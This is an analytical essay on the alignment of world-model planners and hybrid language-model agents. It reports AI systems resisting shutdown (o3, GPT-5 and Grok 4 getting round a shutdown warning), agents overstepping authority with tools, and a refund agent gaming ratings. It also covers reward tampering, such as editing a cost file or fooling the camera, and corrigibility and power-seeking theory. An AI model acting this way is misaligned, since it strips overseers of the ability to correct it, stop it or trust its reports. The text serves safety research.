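Most of the evidence comes from language models that developers train further, and it isn't reassuring. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on harmless data could weaken its refusals. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

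*Your Agent May Misevolve*, published in September 2025 by Shuai Shao and colleagues, is closer to continual learning because the agents learned from their own work. One coding agent kept a memory of its past tasks and used it in new ones. At first it refused nearly all harmful requests, but after building up this memory it refused little more than half, even though its network hadn't changed. The paper also describes a customer-service agent whose records showed that refunds led to good ratings, so it began offering refunds customers hadn't asked for. Grounded rewards would not have prevented this, since the ratings measured real customers' satisfaction.

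Results from 2026 are more mixed. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, the benefit of training a model on text about well-behaved AI lasted through ordinary further training but didn't protect the model from later training on narrowly harmful data. Safety training can evidently last through some kinds of learning, but an agent in the world can't limit itself to those kinds. None of these studies followed a capable world-model agent through months of its own experience, so we don't know how fast its values would drift.

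### Correcting an agent as it learns

An agent that keeps learning can develop faults, but it can also learn to correct them. A frozen model repeats a mistake for every user until its developer releases a new version, while a continual learner could stop the same day. Developers could mix safety examples into its experience for as long as it runs, and the Anthropic study suggests that these should resemble the agent's real work, not only conversation. They could also pass a correction from one copy of the agent to all the others.

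For that to work, the agent has to remain able to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in 2024 that standard neural networks gradually lose this ability when they train on one task after another. In one test, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of image, then two new kinds, and so on. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler linear model's. Regularly resetting a few little-used units kept the network adaptable. Without this repair, an old agent might respond less to a correction than a new one would.

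Supervisors also have to correct an agent before it is good enough at planning to avoid correction. That favours strict supervision early on, when mistakes are small and visible. But early supervision gives no assurance about the agent's later behaviour, because the agent gets better at predicting its supervisors as it learns.

Developers could compromise by letting an agent gather experience continuously but learn from it in batches. They would test each updated version before deploying it, and keep the old one in case they needed to go back. This would again give them a fixed system to test, but the agent would adapt more slowly. A health assistant that updated once a month might spend weeks recommending hard runs to someone who had just developed a heart condition, unless its developers had given it another way to account for the condition between updates.

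## Does the theory of utility maximisers apply again?

The health assistant in the previous section hid the paint shaker because hiding it scored best over a month. Before chatbots, writers on AI risk such as Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom made similar arguments about an idealised agent that has fixed preferences and always takes the action that serves them best. Language models made this theory seem less relevant, but a planner that searches for the lowest predicted cost looks much more like the idealised agent.

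The ideal agent maximises expected utility. It gives every possible outcome a number, its utility U, weights each number by the outcome's probability, and takes the action with the highest total:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome).

Suppose an agent can buy heating fuel for a greenhouse today or wait for a lower price. Buying today has a utility of 0. Waiting has an 80% chance of a saving worth 10 and a 20% chance of a frozen crop worth −100. The expected utility of waiting is 8 − 20 = −12, so the agent buys today.

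Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued that such agents would often pursue the same means to very different ends, an idea known as instrumental convergence. An agent that wants healthy tomatoes and one that wants low fuel bills both do worse if somebody switches them off and better if they have more money.

Many researchers thought the theory described language models badly. A language model has no separate utility function, and it picked up many human norms along with its goals. Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that, told to cure cancer quickly, gave everyone tumours to run more trials. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad reports that when he put this plan to GPT-4o, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. One reply in a chat is weak evidence of what a system would do over a long task. Still, a planner designed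 only to minimise the number of days until a cure would have no reason to refuse.

### How closely a planner fits

**An explicit objective.** The theory fits these systems exactly on this point, because engineers write the cost function or train it as a separate part. Every plan gets a single number, so the planner can compare any two plans, and its rankings never form a cycle.

Planners search over consequences, but not quite as expected utility maximisation requires. Many world models predict one future, often close to the average of the possible ones. Suppose the target is 20 °C and the cost is the number of degrees away from it. If a heater setting is equally likely to produce 15 °C or 25 °C, such a model may predict 20 °C, so the planner calculates a cost of 0 when the expected cost is 5. A planner that compares plans by their worst outcomes, as LeCun suggests for uncertain situations,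 isn't maximising expected utility either.

The theory assumes a **long horizon**, and today's planners fit this assumption worst. LeWorldModel and LeWAM mostly pursue goals 25 time steps away, and a planner that looks three hours ahead gains nothing from preventing a shutdown next week. Adding a critic or planning at several levels would extend the horizon. Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue goals for months or years.

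**Stable preferences.** LeCun's configurator changes the weights in the cost function from task to task. Suppose the weights favour the crop in the morning, so the agent pays €1 to swap a small heater for a large one. In the evening they favour saving fuel, so it pays €1 to swap back. It loses €2 a day and ends each day with the heater it started with. A commenter on *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* argued that an agent that can be exploited this way need not count as a utility maximiser. Another replied that it still calculates expected values at each moment, which may be enough to make it seek power.

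How long an agent keeps the same set of weights seems to matter more than whether we call it a utility maximiser. An agent whose task changes every hour has little reason to protect its plans for tomorrow. But if engineers trained the configurator to lower the fixed intrinsic cost over many months, the whole system could have stable preferences even though its tasks kept changing.

### Do capable agents become coherent?

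The older theory was supposed to apply to agents of any design. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions acts as if it maximises expected utility. According to coherence arguments, an agent that violates these conditions will lose money, so training and competition should remove the violations.

The philosopher Adam Bales has argued that this reasoning fails. One weak point is completeness, the condition that an agent must either prefer one of two options or be exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent has no preference between a crate of tomatoes and a crate of cucumbers, and still has none when €1 is added to the tomatoes. It might then swap tomatoes plus €1 for cucumbers, and the cucumbers for tomatoes alone, and end up €1 poorer. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, pointed out that the agent can avoid this loss and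 keep its incomplete preferences by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection, that any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. So nobody can predict an agent's behaviour from the claim that it maximises utility without first limiting what the utility can depend on.

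These objections matter most for language models and other trained policies, because it is unclear whether training produces coherent preferences. They give little reassurance about a planner with a numerical cost, because its engineers have built in complete preferences. Engineers could instead build in a different rule, as Thornley's own proposal would require.

### Power-seeking theorems

Suppose an agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads only to permanent shutdown, while the right door lets the agent pick any of three other outcomes. If we draw the four rewards independently from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so the right door is optimal three times in four.

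Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this idea into a general theory. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to earn future reward from there:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward the agent can earn starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The average is over many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, while a state from which the agent can move to any of three states, including the current one, and stay there has a power of 3/4.

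The main theorems of Turner and colleagues don't require random rewards. The theorems apply to any reward function and compare the ways of rearranging which outcome gets which reward. If the rewards behind the doors are 4 for shutdown and 1, 2 and 3 for the other outcomes, the left door, which leads to shutdown, is best, but it is best in only 6 of the 24 possible arrangements. Turner and colleagues prove that when one choice leads to a copy of everything the other offers, and more, at least as many arrangements favour it as favour the other. They conclude that for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, most arrangements favour avoiding shutdown.

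Power in this sense can be harmless. By the same reasoning, most reward functions favour not smashing a vase, since a broken vase leaves fewer options.

#### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorem counts possible arrangements of reward, whereas designers choose one on purpose and, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, try to choose a good one. The theorem also covers only optimal behaviour in environments with finitely many states, all fully visible to the agent. Turner and colleagues expect the main conclusions to extend further, but they don't establish when an agent that seeks power would take it from people.

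*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, extends the theory to trained agents. It assumes that the agent learns a reward function that gives the right behaviour in every situation it met in training, and that all such functions are equally likely. The agent then reaches a new situation where it can shut down or move among states it has never seen. If a learned function favours shutdown, we can swap its reward for shutdown with its reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. The new function favours staying on if the agent cares enough about the future. With nine such states, the agent has at most a one in ten chance of accepting shutdown.

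The weak assumption is that all the reward functions are equally likely. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) gives the example of an unattended albino snake. Someone who has learned not to steal other pets will leave the snake alone, however many ways there are to misuse it. He thinks modern AI systems generalise in much the same way.

Thorstad also questions the counting of states. Suppose engineers replaced the single shutdown state with a large "Dreamland" of harmless states that the agent could never leave, in which it might count different numbers of sheep. Most arrangements of reward would then favour going to Dreamland. If a sensible agent would treat Dreamland as another way of being off, then counting states is a poor guide to what it will do.

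Both are good objections to reading the theorems as forecasts. But Thorstad's confidence in generalisation comes largely from language models, which have learned the concept of theft. The reward model in the driving game seems to have learned to score grey above green, and a planner that uses such a model could go wrong in new scenes even if its rewards were not drawn at random.

For a particular planner, we can look at its cost function directly instead of counting reward functions. In the greenhouse, switching the agent off lets the temperature fall, and the cost function penalises cold. A planner that could foresee the shutdown and prevent it with little added penalty would therefore do so.

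### The off-switch game

An agent that lets people correct it is called corrigible. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues wrote that such an agent should tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, not deceive its programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, explores how uncertainty could give an agent a reason to accept correction. In the game, a robot wants whatever a human wants, but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

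Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A human who always judges correctly would allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 = 6.

People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring yields

6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e.

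At e = 0.4 this is 2, the same as acting at once, so the robot has no incentive to defer. In this example, the robot gains from deferring only if the human's error rate is below the chance that the action is bad. A robot that became 99% sure its action was good would defer only to a human who was wrong less than 1% of the time. More learning can therefore make the robot less willing to accept correction, which is a problem if its confidence is misplaced.

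The numbers here are for a human who is equally likely to make either kind of mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

LeCun's planner may be uncertain about what will happen, but it treats its cost function as correct. To give it a reason to defer to humans, engineers would have to design it to be uncertain about the cost function too, and to treat human decisions as evidence about the right one.

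Thorstad is more optimistic, because a request to shut down carries information. His dog wants to eat something disgusting, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that cares about people could treat an urgent request as evidence that its plan may be catastrophic. But for a planner that measures only the distance to a goal picture, the same request would be evidence that someone was about to interrupt its plan.

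Language models have also resisted shutdown, without an explicit utility function. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In tests by a Google DeepMind team, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. These results are weak evidence for the older theory, because the resistance may have come mostly from unclear instructions and nothing dangerous was at stake.

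### Reward tampering

An agent that can change its surroundings might also change the process that supplies its reward. Daniel Dewey argued in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that a capable reinforcement learner would do this if it could, because it aims to receive reward, not to do the task the reward stands for. He proposed instead agents that score outcomes with a utility function and can be uncertain which function is right.

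Suppose the greenhouse agent can edit the file that holds its cost function. The table compares plan B, which had the lowest cost in the first section, with a plan to edit the file and leave the heater off.

| Plan | Cost the agent will record | Cost under today's function |
|---|---|---|
| Heat the greenhouse (plan B) | 5 | 5 |
| Set all future costs to zero, heater off | 0 | 18 |

An agent that minimises the cost it will later record edits the file containing its cost function, while an agent that judges predicted temperatures by its current cost function heats the greenhouse. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2019) analysed this difference in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Judging plans by the current objective removes the agent's reason to rewrite that objective, but the agent can still tamper with the objective's inputs, for example by warming the thermometer.

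It can also make the agent resist correction. If the grower wants to lower the target to 17 °C, the current function gives every hour at 17 °C a penalty of 3, so the agent has a reason to lock the file. Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that plans as if its current objective will govern all its later actions, even though people may change it. Such an agent sees no benefit in locking the file, but it also has no reason to keep the file editable.

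The simple planning cycle in the first section already comes close to this. The planner scores a whole sequence of actions as though it will carry them all out, and doesn't consider that it might choose the later ones using a different cost function. Adding a critic weakens the protection. If tampering ever lowered the recorded costs, LeCun's critic would learn to predict lower costs for states that lead to tampering. MuZero and Dreamer have the same risk because they learn from recorded rewards.

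Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made a broader argument in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). Suppose a screen displays a number for how well the world is going, a camera points at the screen, and the agent's reward is the number the camera reads. The agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that its reward is the number on the screen and the hypothesis that its reward is the number the camera reads. A capable agent could test these by putting a piece of paper with a higher number in front of the camera. Once it learned that the paper raised its reward, it would have a reason to stop people from removing the paper.

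Their argument assumes that the agent plans well under uncertainty, can run the test without losing much reward, has no strong bias towards the intended hypothesis, and has enough options to secure its reward even if people try to stop it. Today's world-model agents don't meet these conditions. Silver and Sutton's proposed agents would come much closer to meeting them, since they would explore for years and learn what produces their rewards.

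### Pointing at something in a learned world

A planner that judges plans by its current objective still needs an objective that refers to the right thing. In 2011, Peter de Blanc described one difficulty, which he called an ontological crisis. It occurs when an agent replaces the model used to define its goal.

Suppose the greenhouse agent starts with a model that has a single temperature and a goal of keeping it at 20 °C. After more learning, its model has separate temperatures for the air, the soil and the leaves. The old goal could now refer to any of them or to an average, and the crop's survival could depend on which is chosen. De Blanc proposed translating the goal by finding the correspondence between the old and new models that makes their behaviour most similar. This could work when the new model refines the old one, but similar behaviour doesn't guarantee that the translated goal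 preserves what the grower cared about.

John Wentworth's pointers problem arises because people mostly care about things in their own picture of the world, such as a healthy plant or a satisfied customer, rather than about sensor readings. The agent's world model may have no variable that matches such a thing, or several that match until conditions change. Even a perfect prediction of every camera image would leave open which feature of those images the grower wanted. If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, described earlier, is true, a match is more likely.

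Current planners avoid part of the problem by using a picture as the goal. If retraining changes what the model's latent numbers represent, an engineer can encode the picture again, but a fixed cost term that reads particular latent numbers may no longer measure what it was meant to. Even so, a picture of red tomatoes doesn't specify whether the grower wants ripe fruit, red fruit or a copy of the picture in front of the camera.

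### Agents with no stake in when they stop

Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six conditions, an agent that prefers what it expects from staying on will try to stop anyone pressing its shutdown button, while one that prefers being off will try to get the button pressed. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) points out that such theorems assume complete preferences. Thornley proposes giving up that assumption.

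The agent would have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long. For example, it would prefer a good ten-hour plan to a bad one, but have no preference between any ten-hour plan and any twenty-hour plan. When it can choose the length, it would choose at random and then do as well as it can in that time. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that this condition, together with others, implies what he calls neutrality, which means that the agent never gives up anything it values just to make one shutdown time more likely than another.

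#### Training for neutrality

The training method makes an agent repeat the same task without remembering its earlier choices. Its reward on run i is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (score / best possible score for that length).

Here k is the number of available lengths, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen the present length, and λ is slightly below 1. Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent chose the long one on both of its first two runs. On the third run, the multiplier is 0.9 for the long length and 1.11 for the short one. Since the agent can't remember which length has the higher multiplier, its best policy is to choose each with equal probability.

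Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, showed that simple agents could learn this while collecting coins in a small grid. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks and tested them on grids they hadn't seen. The October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports neutrality scores of about 0.75 for these agents, where 1 means choosing evenly between two lengths and ordinary agents score 0. The agents also collected 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 64% to 67% for ordinary agents.

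In the update, the researchers replaced their earlier language-model results after finding that the order of the options had partly caused them. They retrained four models of between 8 and 20 billion parameters. On new tasks, these models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for neutrality, while models given ordinary fine-tuning scored below 0.06. A harder test gave the models a way to influence shutdown that used resources, a kind of choice they hadn't met in training. In one example, a model writing a legal summary could put effort into extending its running time.

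| Choice | Chance of early and late shutdown | Score if early, if late | Expected score | Sum of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the shutdown time alone | 65%, 35% | 3, 9 | 5.1 | 12 |
| Spend effort on a later shutdown | 25%, 75% | 1, 7 | 5.5 | 8 |

An expected-utility maximiser gives something up to delay shutdown, but a neutral agent doesn't, because it would do worse at either shutdown time. Answers that gave something up to influence shutdown were 5 to 20 percentage points less common after the new training than after ordinary fine-tuning. This is a real effect, but it was measured on written choices with invented scores, not on attempts to stop an actual shutdown.

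#### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that there are often good reasons to prefer longer running times. If pressing a button gives an agent time to collect a far more valuable coin, a neutral agent still presses it only half the time, and the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large. The tests don't count this loss, because they compare each agent with the best result for the length it chose. Thornley expects less random behaviour in realistic settings, where an agent can't determine its shutdown time and would act as if it couldn't change the probabilities. Even so, the neutral choice in the table gives up 0.4 points on average.

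Neutrality also covers only part of corrigibility. An agent that won't pay to prevent shutdown won't pay to repair a broken shutdown button either.

Engineers might not have to train neutrality into a planner. Cullen and colleagues describe a stronger condition under which an agent ranks plans by adding up their values at each possible shutdown time, leaving out the probabilities, as in the last column of the table. A planner could use this sum as its score, but it would need a world model that predicts results separately for each shutdown time. The published tests didn't include a planner of this kind.

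### Which results carry over

The problems of tampering and pointing apply most directly to real designs. They arise from how an agent computes its score and what that score refers to, so engineers can look for them in a small planner without assuming perfect rationality. The off-switch game is also a useful warning, because a planner that treats its cost function as certain has no built-in reason to defer to people.

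The power-seeking theorems rest on assumptions that present designs don't meet. LeWorldModel plans over short periods, and its tasks contain no operator who might switch it off, so it cannot plan to stay on. A system that kept one objective for months and had a world model that included its own operators would fit the older theory much more closely. Silver and Sutton's health assistant would have both features.

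## Do hybrid systems inherit a language model's alignment?

Developers could avoid some of these problems by keeping a language model in the system. A hybrid system joins a language model to a separate world model, planner or reward-trained controller. The language model brings norms from human text and the safety training its developers added, but these protect people only if they affect the system's final action. Whether they do depends mostly on which part of the system chooses that action.

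### Four ways to join the parts

| Role of the language model | What chooses the action | Where the objective sits | Last point at which the language model's training can affect the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans, and consults a world model | The language model | In its instructions | The final choice between plans |
| Serves as the world model | A program that compares the language model's scores | In its instructions and the scores it gives | Each prediction and score |
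| Turns instructions into a goal or reward | A separate planner | In the goal or reward it wrote | The writing, before planning starts |
| Shares one network with the controller | The shared network | In habits that further training has shaped | Every action, if those habits survive the further training |

Suppose the greenhouse has a gas heater and a roof vent that lets the fumes out. With the vent closed, the greenhouse warms faster on less gas, but carbon monoxide could build up and kill a worker inside. The world model was trained on records of temperature and gas use, so it does not predict fumes. A language model's training text includes many warnings about gas heaters in closed rooms.

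**The language model plans.** In *WebSynthesis* (2025), a language-model agent explores websites in simulation. A second model, trained for this purpose, predicts the page that would follow each action, and the simulated visits become training examples. A similar agent controlling a greenhouse would read "vent closed, heater on full: 20 °C in two hours" and could reject the plan because the closed vent would trap fumes. It would probably miss the danger if the plan read "actuator 4 = 0". It would also have no control over which plan was chosen if a search algorithm ranked the plans by predicted temperature and the language model only suggested them.

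**The language model predicts.** WebDreamer, the web agent in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), prompts a language model to predict what each possible action would lead to and to score the result before the agent acts. In the greenhouse example, the model might predict that fumes will collect and give the plan a very low score. If the prompt asks only for the temperature, the model may leave out the fumes. Because the same model makes the prediction and scores it, one mistaken belief can make both wrong.

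**The language model writes the objective.** Wenhao Yu and colleagues at Google DeepMind built such a system, Language to Rewards, in 2023. A language model turned an instruction into reward code, and a planner searched for robot movements that scored well. The planner used a hand-built physics simulator, but a learned world model could replace the simulator. In the greenhouse, the language model might write "reach 20 °C and save gas", and the planner would then close the vent. The plan would not go back to the language model, which might have rejected it.

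**One network handles both language and action.** In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025) trained a small Gemini model to play video games, first from recorded human play and then from reward. The model outputs keyboard and mouse commands as text. Genie 3 generates some of its practice worlds but doesn't plan for it. If a greenhouse agent trained this way had been rewarded many times for closing the vent, it might still be able to explain carbon monoxide poisoning when asked, yet close the vent when told to warm the greenhouse.

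### Refusing in chat, complying as an agent

Language models that use tools give the best evidence on whether refusals carry over to actions. A tool call is text in a fixed format that another program carries out. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites an early case in which a browser agent based on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours when people reworded the requests, although the model refused the same requests in chat.

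Their own tests put six leading models of early 2026 in mock workplaces with access to tools, such as one for querying patient records. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden calls in 80% of the attempts to misuse it, and the other five models in 21% to 33%. Most of Claude's lead came from not using tools. When the models did call a tool, each avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

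Some models refused a request in writing and also made a forbidden tool call in the same interaction. When the prompt encouraged tool use, this happened in 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals and 7% of Claude's. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text only after the last tool call, so a model may sometimes have fetched the records and then declined to reveal them. The tools were also fake, and both developers have since released newer models.

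In one run, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it but still requested four passwords and keys, reasoning that the system's access controls would stop it if necessary, which they did. A language model in a hybrid system could rely on the planner's guardrails in the same way, while the guardrails' designers were relying on the language model.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) matched each harmful chat request with a version that gave the model tools. They then counted how often a model made an unsafe tool call after refusing the request in chat.

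| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on those requests, neutral prompt | Unsafe calls on those requests, safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 63% | 39% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 25% | 3% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 25% | 23% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 8% | 4% |

Qwen and Llama refused equally often in chat but behaved very differently with tools, so a chat test would have poorly predicted how either model behaved with tools. However, the requests with tools named the tools, and this change in wording may account for part of the difference between chat and tool use. The researchers recorded the tool calls without executing them.

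They also measured activity along each model's refusal direction, the direction in its internal state linked to refusing. This activity fell in four of the five models when tools were available, and lower activity predicted unsafe calls in all five. But restoring the activity to its chat level prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models. It prevented 90% in Gemma, almost entirely because Gemma stopped calling tools. The activity seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. A greenhouse agent with higher activity might leave the heater off instead of opening the vent.

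### Training on images and actions

Refusals can also depend on the kind of answer a model gives about an image. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model refused 78.0% of harmful requests when it answered questions about pictures, but only 9.7% when it had to mark where something was. Further safety training raised these rates to 92.9% and 96.5%, so the weakness could be fixed, but only after someone had tested the new kind of output.

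According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), developers usually build robot controllers by taking a network pretrained on images and text and training it to copy recorded robot demonstrations. The recordings show how to do a task but rarely include an instruction the robot should refuse.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested the result in *HazardArena* with pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movements. In one pair, a robot hands either a harmless object or a dangerous one to a soft mannequin representing a baby. They trained a controller called π0 only on the safe tasks, then ran each instruction 100 times on a real robot arm.

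| Training | Safe tasks completed | Hazardous tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe demonstrations only | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| Safe demonstrations and examples of backing away from hazards | 47.4% | 0.4% |

For the baby, the controller trained only on safe demonstrations completed 89% of the safe handovers and 82% of the hazardous ones. When its training also included examples of backing away, it completed none of the hazardous ones. In simulation, adding such examples worked less well when the safe and hazardous instructions looked alike.

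Chen and colleagues found that as training improved the robots' skill on safe tasks, the robots also completed more hazardous ones. This doesn't prove that the training erased any refusals, because an unskilled robot can't complete a dangerous task either. The researchers compared early and late versions of the controllers but didn't measure how often the original language model refused. Their results do show that any knowledge of danger in the language model didn't stop the robot. A separate vision-language model recognised every electrical and fire hazard they showed it, so the researchers suspect that action training suppresses such knowledge or leaves it unused.

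The SIMA Team found that its final agent scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini in coding, 15.4% lower in maths and 19.5% lower in science, even though its training included some of Gemini's pretraining data to limit such losses. The team didn't compare refusals, which might weaken in a similar way, as they did when other researchers fine-tuned chatbots on harmless text. The SIMA Team also describes its starting point only as a "pretrained" checkpoint, so it is unclear how much safety training the agent could have inherited.

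### Is refusal the wrong kind of safety?

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that extending refusal training to agents is a category error. Instructions for making a poison are harmful whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to recognise and withhold them. But whether an action is harmful depends on what the user has authorised, which isn't in the model's output. For example, the command "close vent" is fine from a grower who has turned off the gas, but dangerous from an agent trying to save fuel.

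They call an action aligned if it meets three conditions at once:

aligned = does the task AND stays within the user's permission AND obeys no planted instruction.

A test that records only whether an agent refused or complied can't check the second condition. An agent that warmed the greenhouse using controls it had no permission to touch would pass.

The paper reports no new measurements. Its figures come from three earlier studies that Li and Zhao co-wrote.

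- Developers had trained a model to resist planted instructions. It still deleted accounts in 78% of attacks that avoided suspicious words, while the untrained version refused.
- Models with this kind of training failed at the first step of 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original.
- Without any such training, leading models kept to the least authority they needed in under 15% of requests.

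These results support the claim that training a model to react to suspicious wording can make an agent both less useful and less safe. Li and Zhao go beyond these results when they conclude that no training can build action safety into a model, because its input lacks the user's permission. Developers can often include that permission in the input. When Cartagena and Teixeira told GPT-5.2 to check that each action was authorised, the share of interactions without a forbidden call rose from 31% to 73%. The robot controllers also learned from examples to avoid hazardous actions, although those hazards were visible in the scene and didn't depend on permission.

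Li and Zhao recommend a separate program that checks every action against a list of permissions. This advice holds even if their stronger claim fails, since GPT-5.2 still made forbidden calls in 27% of cases. In the greenhouse, the program could block any command to close the vent while the gas was on, whichever of the four designs issued it, but only if someone had thought to include that rule.

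### Rewards written by a language model

A language model that writes a reward has to express what the grower wants in quantities the program can measure. Suppose it writes this reward for each hour:

R = −|thermometer reading − 20| − gas used.

Over three hours with the vent open, the world model predicts 18, 19 and 20 °C and six units of gas, for a total of −9. With the vent closed it predicts 19, 20 and 20 °C and four units of gas, for a total of −5, so the planner closes the vent.

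The language model might guard against this by subtracting 100 whenever the carbon monoxide alarm sounds. But if the vent was open throughout the nights in the training data, the alarm never sounded, so the world model will predict that it stays silent and the dangerous plan will still score −5. A penalty for closing the vent while the heater is on would work better, because it depends on the planner's own actions, which don't have to be predicted. But a planner that also controlled the shade screens might draw one across the open vent, blocking it without incurring the penalty.

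The best-known experiments trained policies by reinforcement learning and did not use a planner at run time. In 2023 Jason Ma and colleagues introduced Eureka, in which GPT-4 wrote reward code for simulated robots, read the training results and revised the code. Its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, so language models can be good at writing rewards. But when shown two versions of a running humanoid, 15 of 20 people preferred a slower, steadier one whose reward GPT-4 had revised using human comments. GPT-4 had left things people cared about out of the original reward, and the humanoid gained speed at their expense.

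A language model can also act as the judge. In SIMA 2's self-training, one Gemini model set tasks and another scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. In a game it hadn't seen before, the agent at first scored above 50 on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After self-training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players.

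The same judge supplied both the training signal and these scores, so the scores can't show whether the agent became a better player or just learned to do what the judge rewards. But the SIMA Team also gave a self-trained agent instructions by hand, and it got much further in the game than the original agent, building a shelter within an hour, so at least some of the improvement was real. The experiments on over-optimised reward models suggest that a planner comparing thousands of options with the same judge would be more likely to select ones the judge overrates.

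### The case for inheritance

When one network handles both language and action, concepts it learned from text can guide its actions without specific training. SIMA 2 learned to act from English instructions only, but it also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin. When asked to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that this meant the red house and went there. The concept of a poisoned worker might guide its actions in the same way.

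Safety training can transfer in the same way. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) studied whether language models would fetch a web page to help with a harmful request. They trained models to refuse such requests in plain text, with no examples of tool use. In three cases, the models then made fewer harmful calls and could still use the tool for harmless requests. This is direct evidence that a refusal learned in text can affect an action. However, the effect was incomplete, each case was a single training run, and the same training damaged harmless tool use in other models.

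Readable subgoals give people another chance to intervene. The SIMA Team connected its agent to a larger Gemini model that watched the game and regularly sent instructions in ordinary language. A supervisor could read those instructions and stop a bad one, such as "close the vent". But the larger model might only write "warm the greenhouse to 20 °C" and leave the method to the controller.

A language model could instead veto actions just before they happen. Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model as a judge, giving it the instruction and a camera image and letting it stop the robot before the robot completed a hazardous task. The judge caught 77% of hazards on average, including all those involving electricity, fire or privacy. It caught none of those involving property, such as throwing away valuables, and it wrongly stopped a third of the safe tasks in the fire category. In the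 greenhouse, such a judge might recognise a closed vent above a burning heater if the camera showed both. But a planner that searched for plans the judge would pass could also exploit the judge's errors.

### An experiment that could decide it

A good test would use the same language model in several systems and give them all the same tasks. Researchers would first record how often the model refuses harmful requests in chat. They would then let it act through tools, connect it to a separately trained planner in each of the ways described above, and train a copy of it to control the robot directly. Finally, they would repeat the chat test on that copy to see whether action training had erased the refusals or whether the model still refused in chat but not when controlling the robot.

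The tasks should come in matched pairs, one hazardous and one safe, like Chen and colleagues', and the researchers should count the hazardous task only if the system can do the safe one. Otherwise, a system that lacks the skill to do the hazardous task would look well aligned.

Each system also needs a twin whose language model has had no safety training. Let U₀ be the share of hazardous tasks that the twin completes, and U₁ the share completed by the system with the safety-trained model. Then

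inherited protection = 1 − U₁/U₀.

If the twin completes 40% and the safety-trained system 10%, the hybrid has inherited 75% of the possible protection. A result near zero would mean that safety training had little or no effect on what the system did, however well the language model behaved in chat. A third version, with a hand-written goal instead of a language model, would show how much of the protection comes from the norms in human text and how much from safety training.

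Finally, the researchers should repeat the test with the planner comparing 10,000 plans instead of 100. If the protection stays at 75%, developers could reasonably rely on it. If it falls, the planner is finding harmful plans that the language model fails to recognise as harmful.

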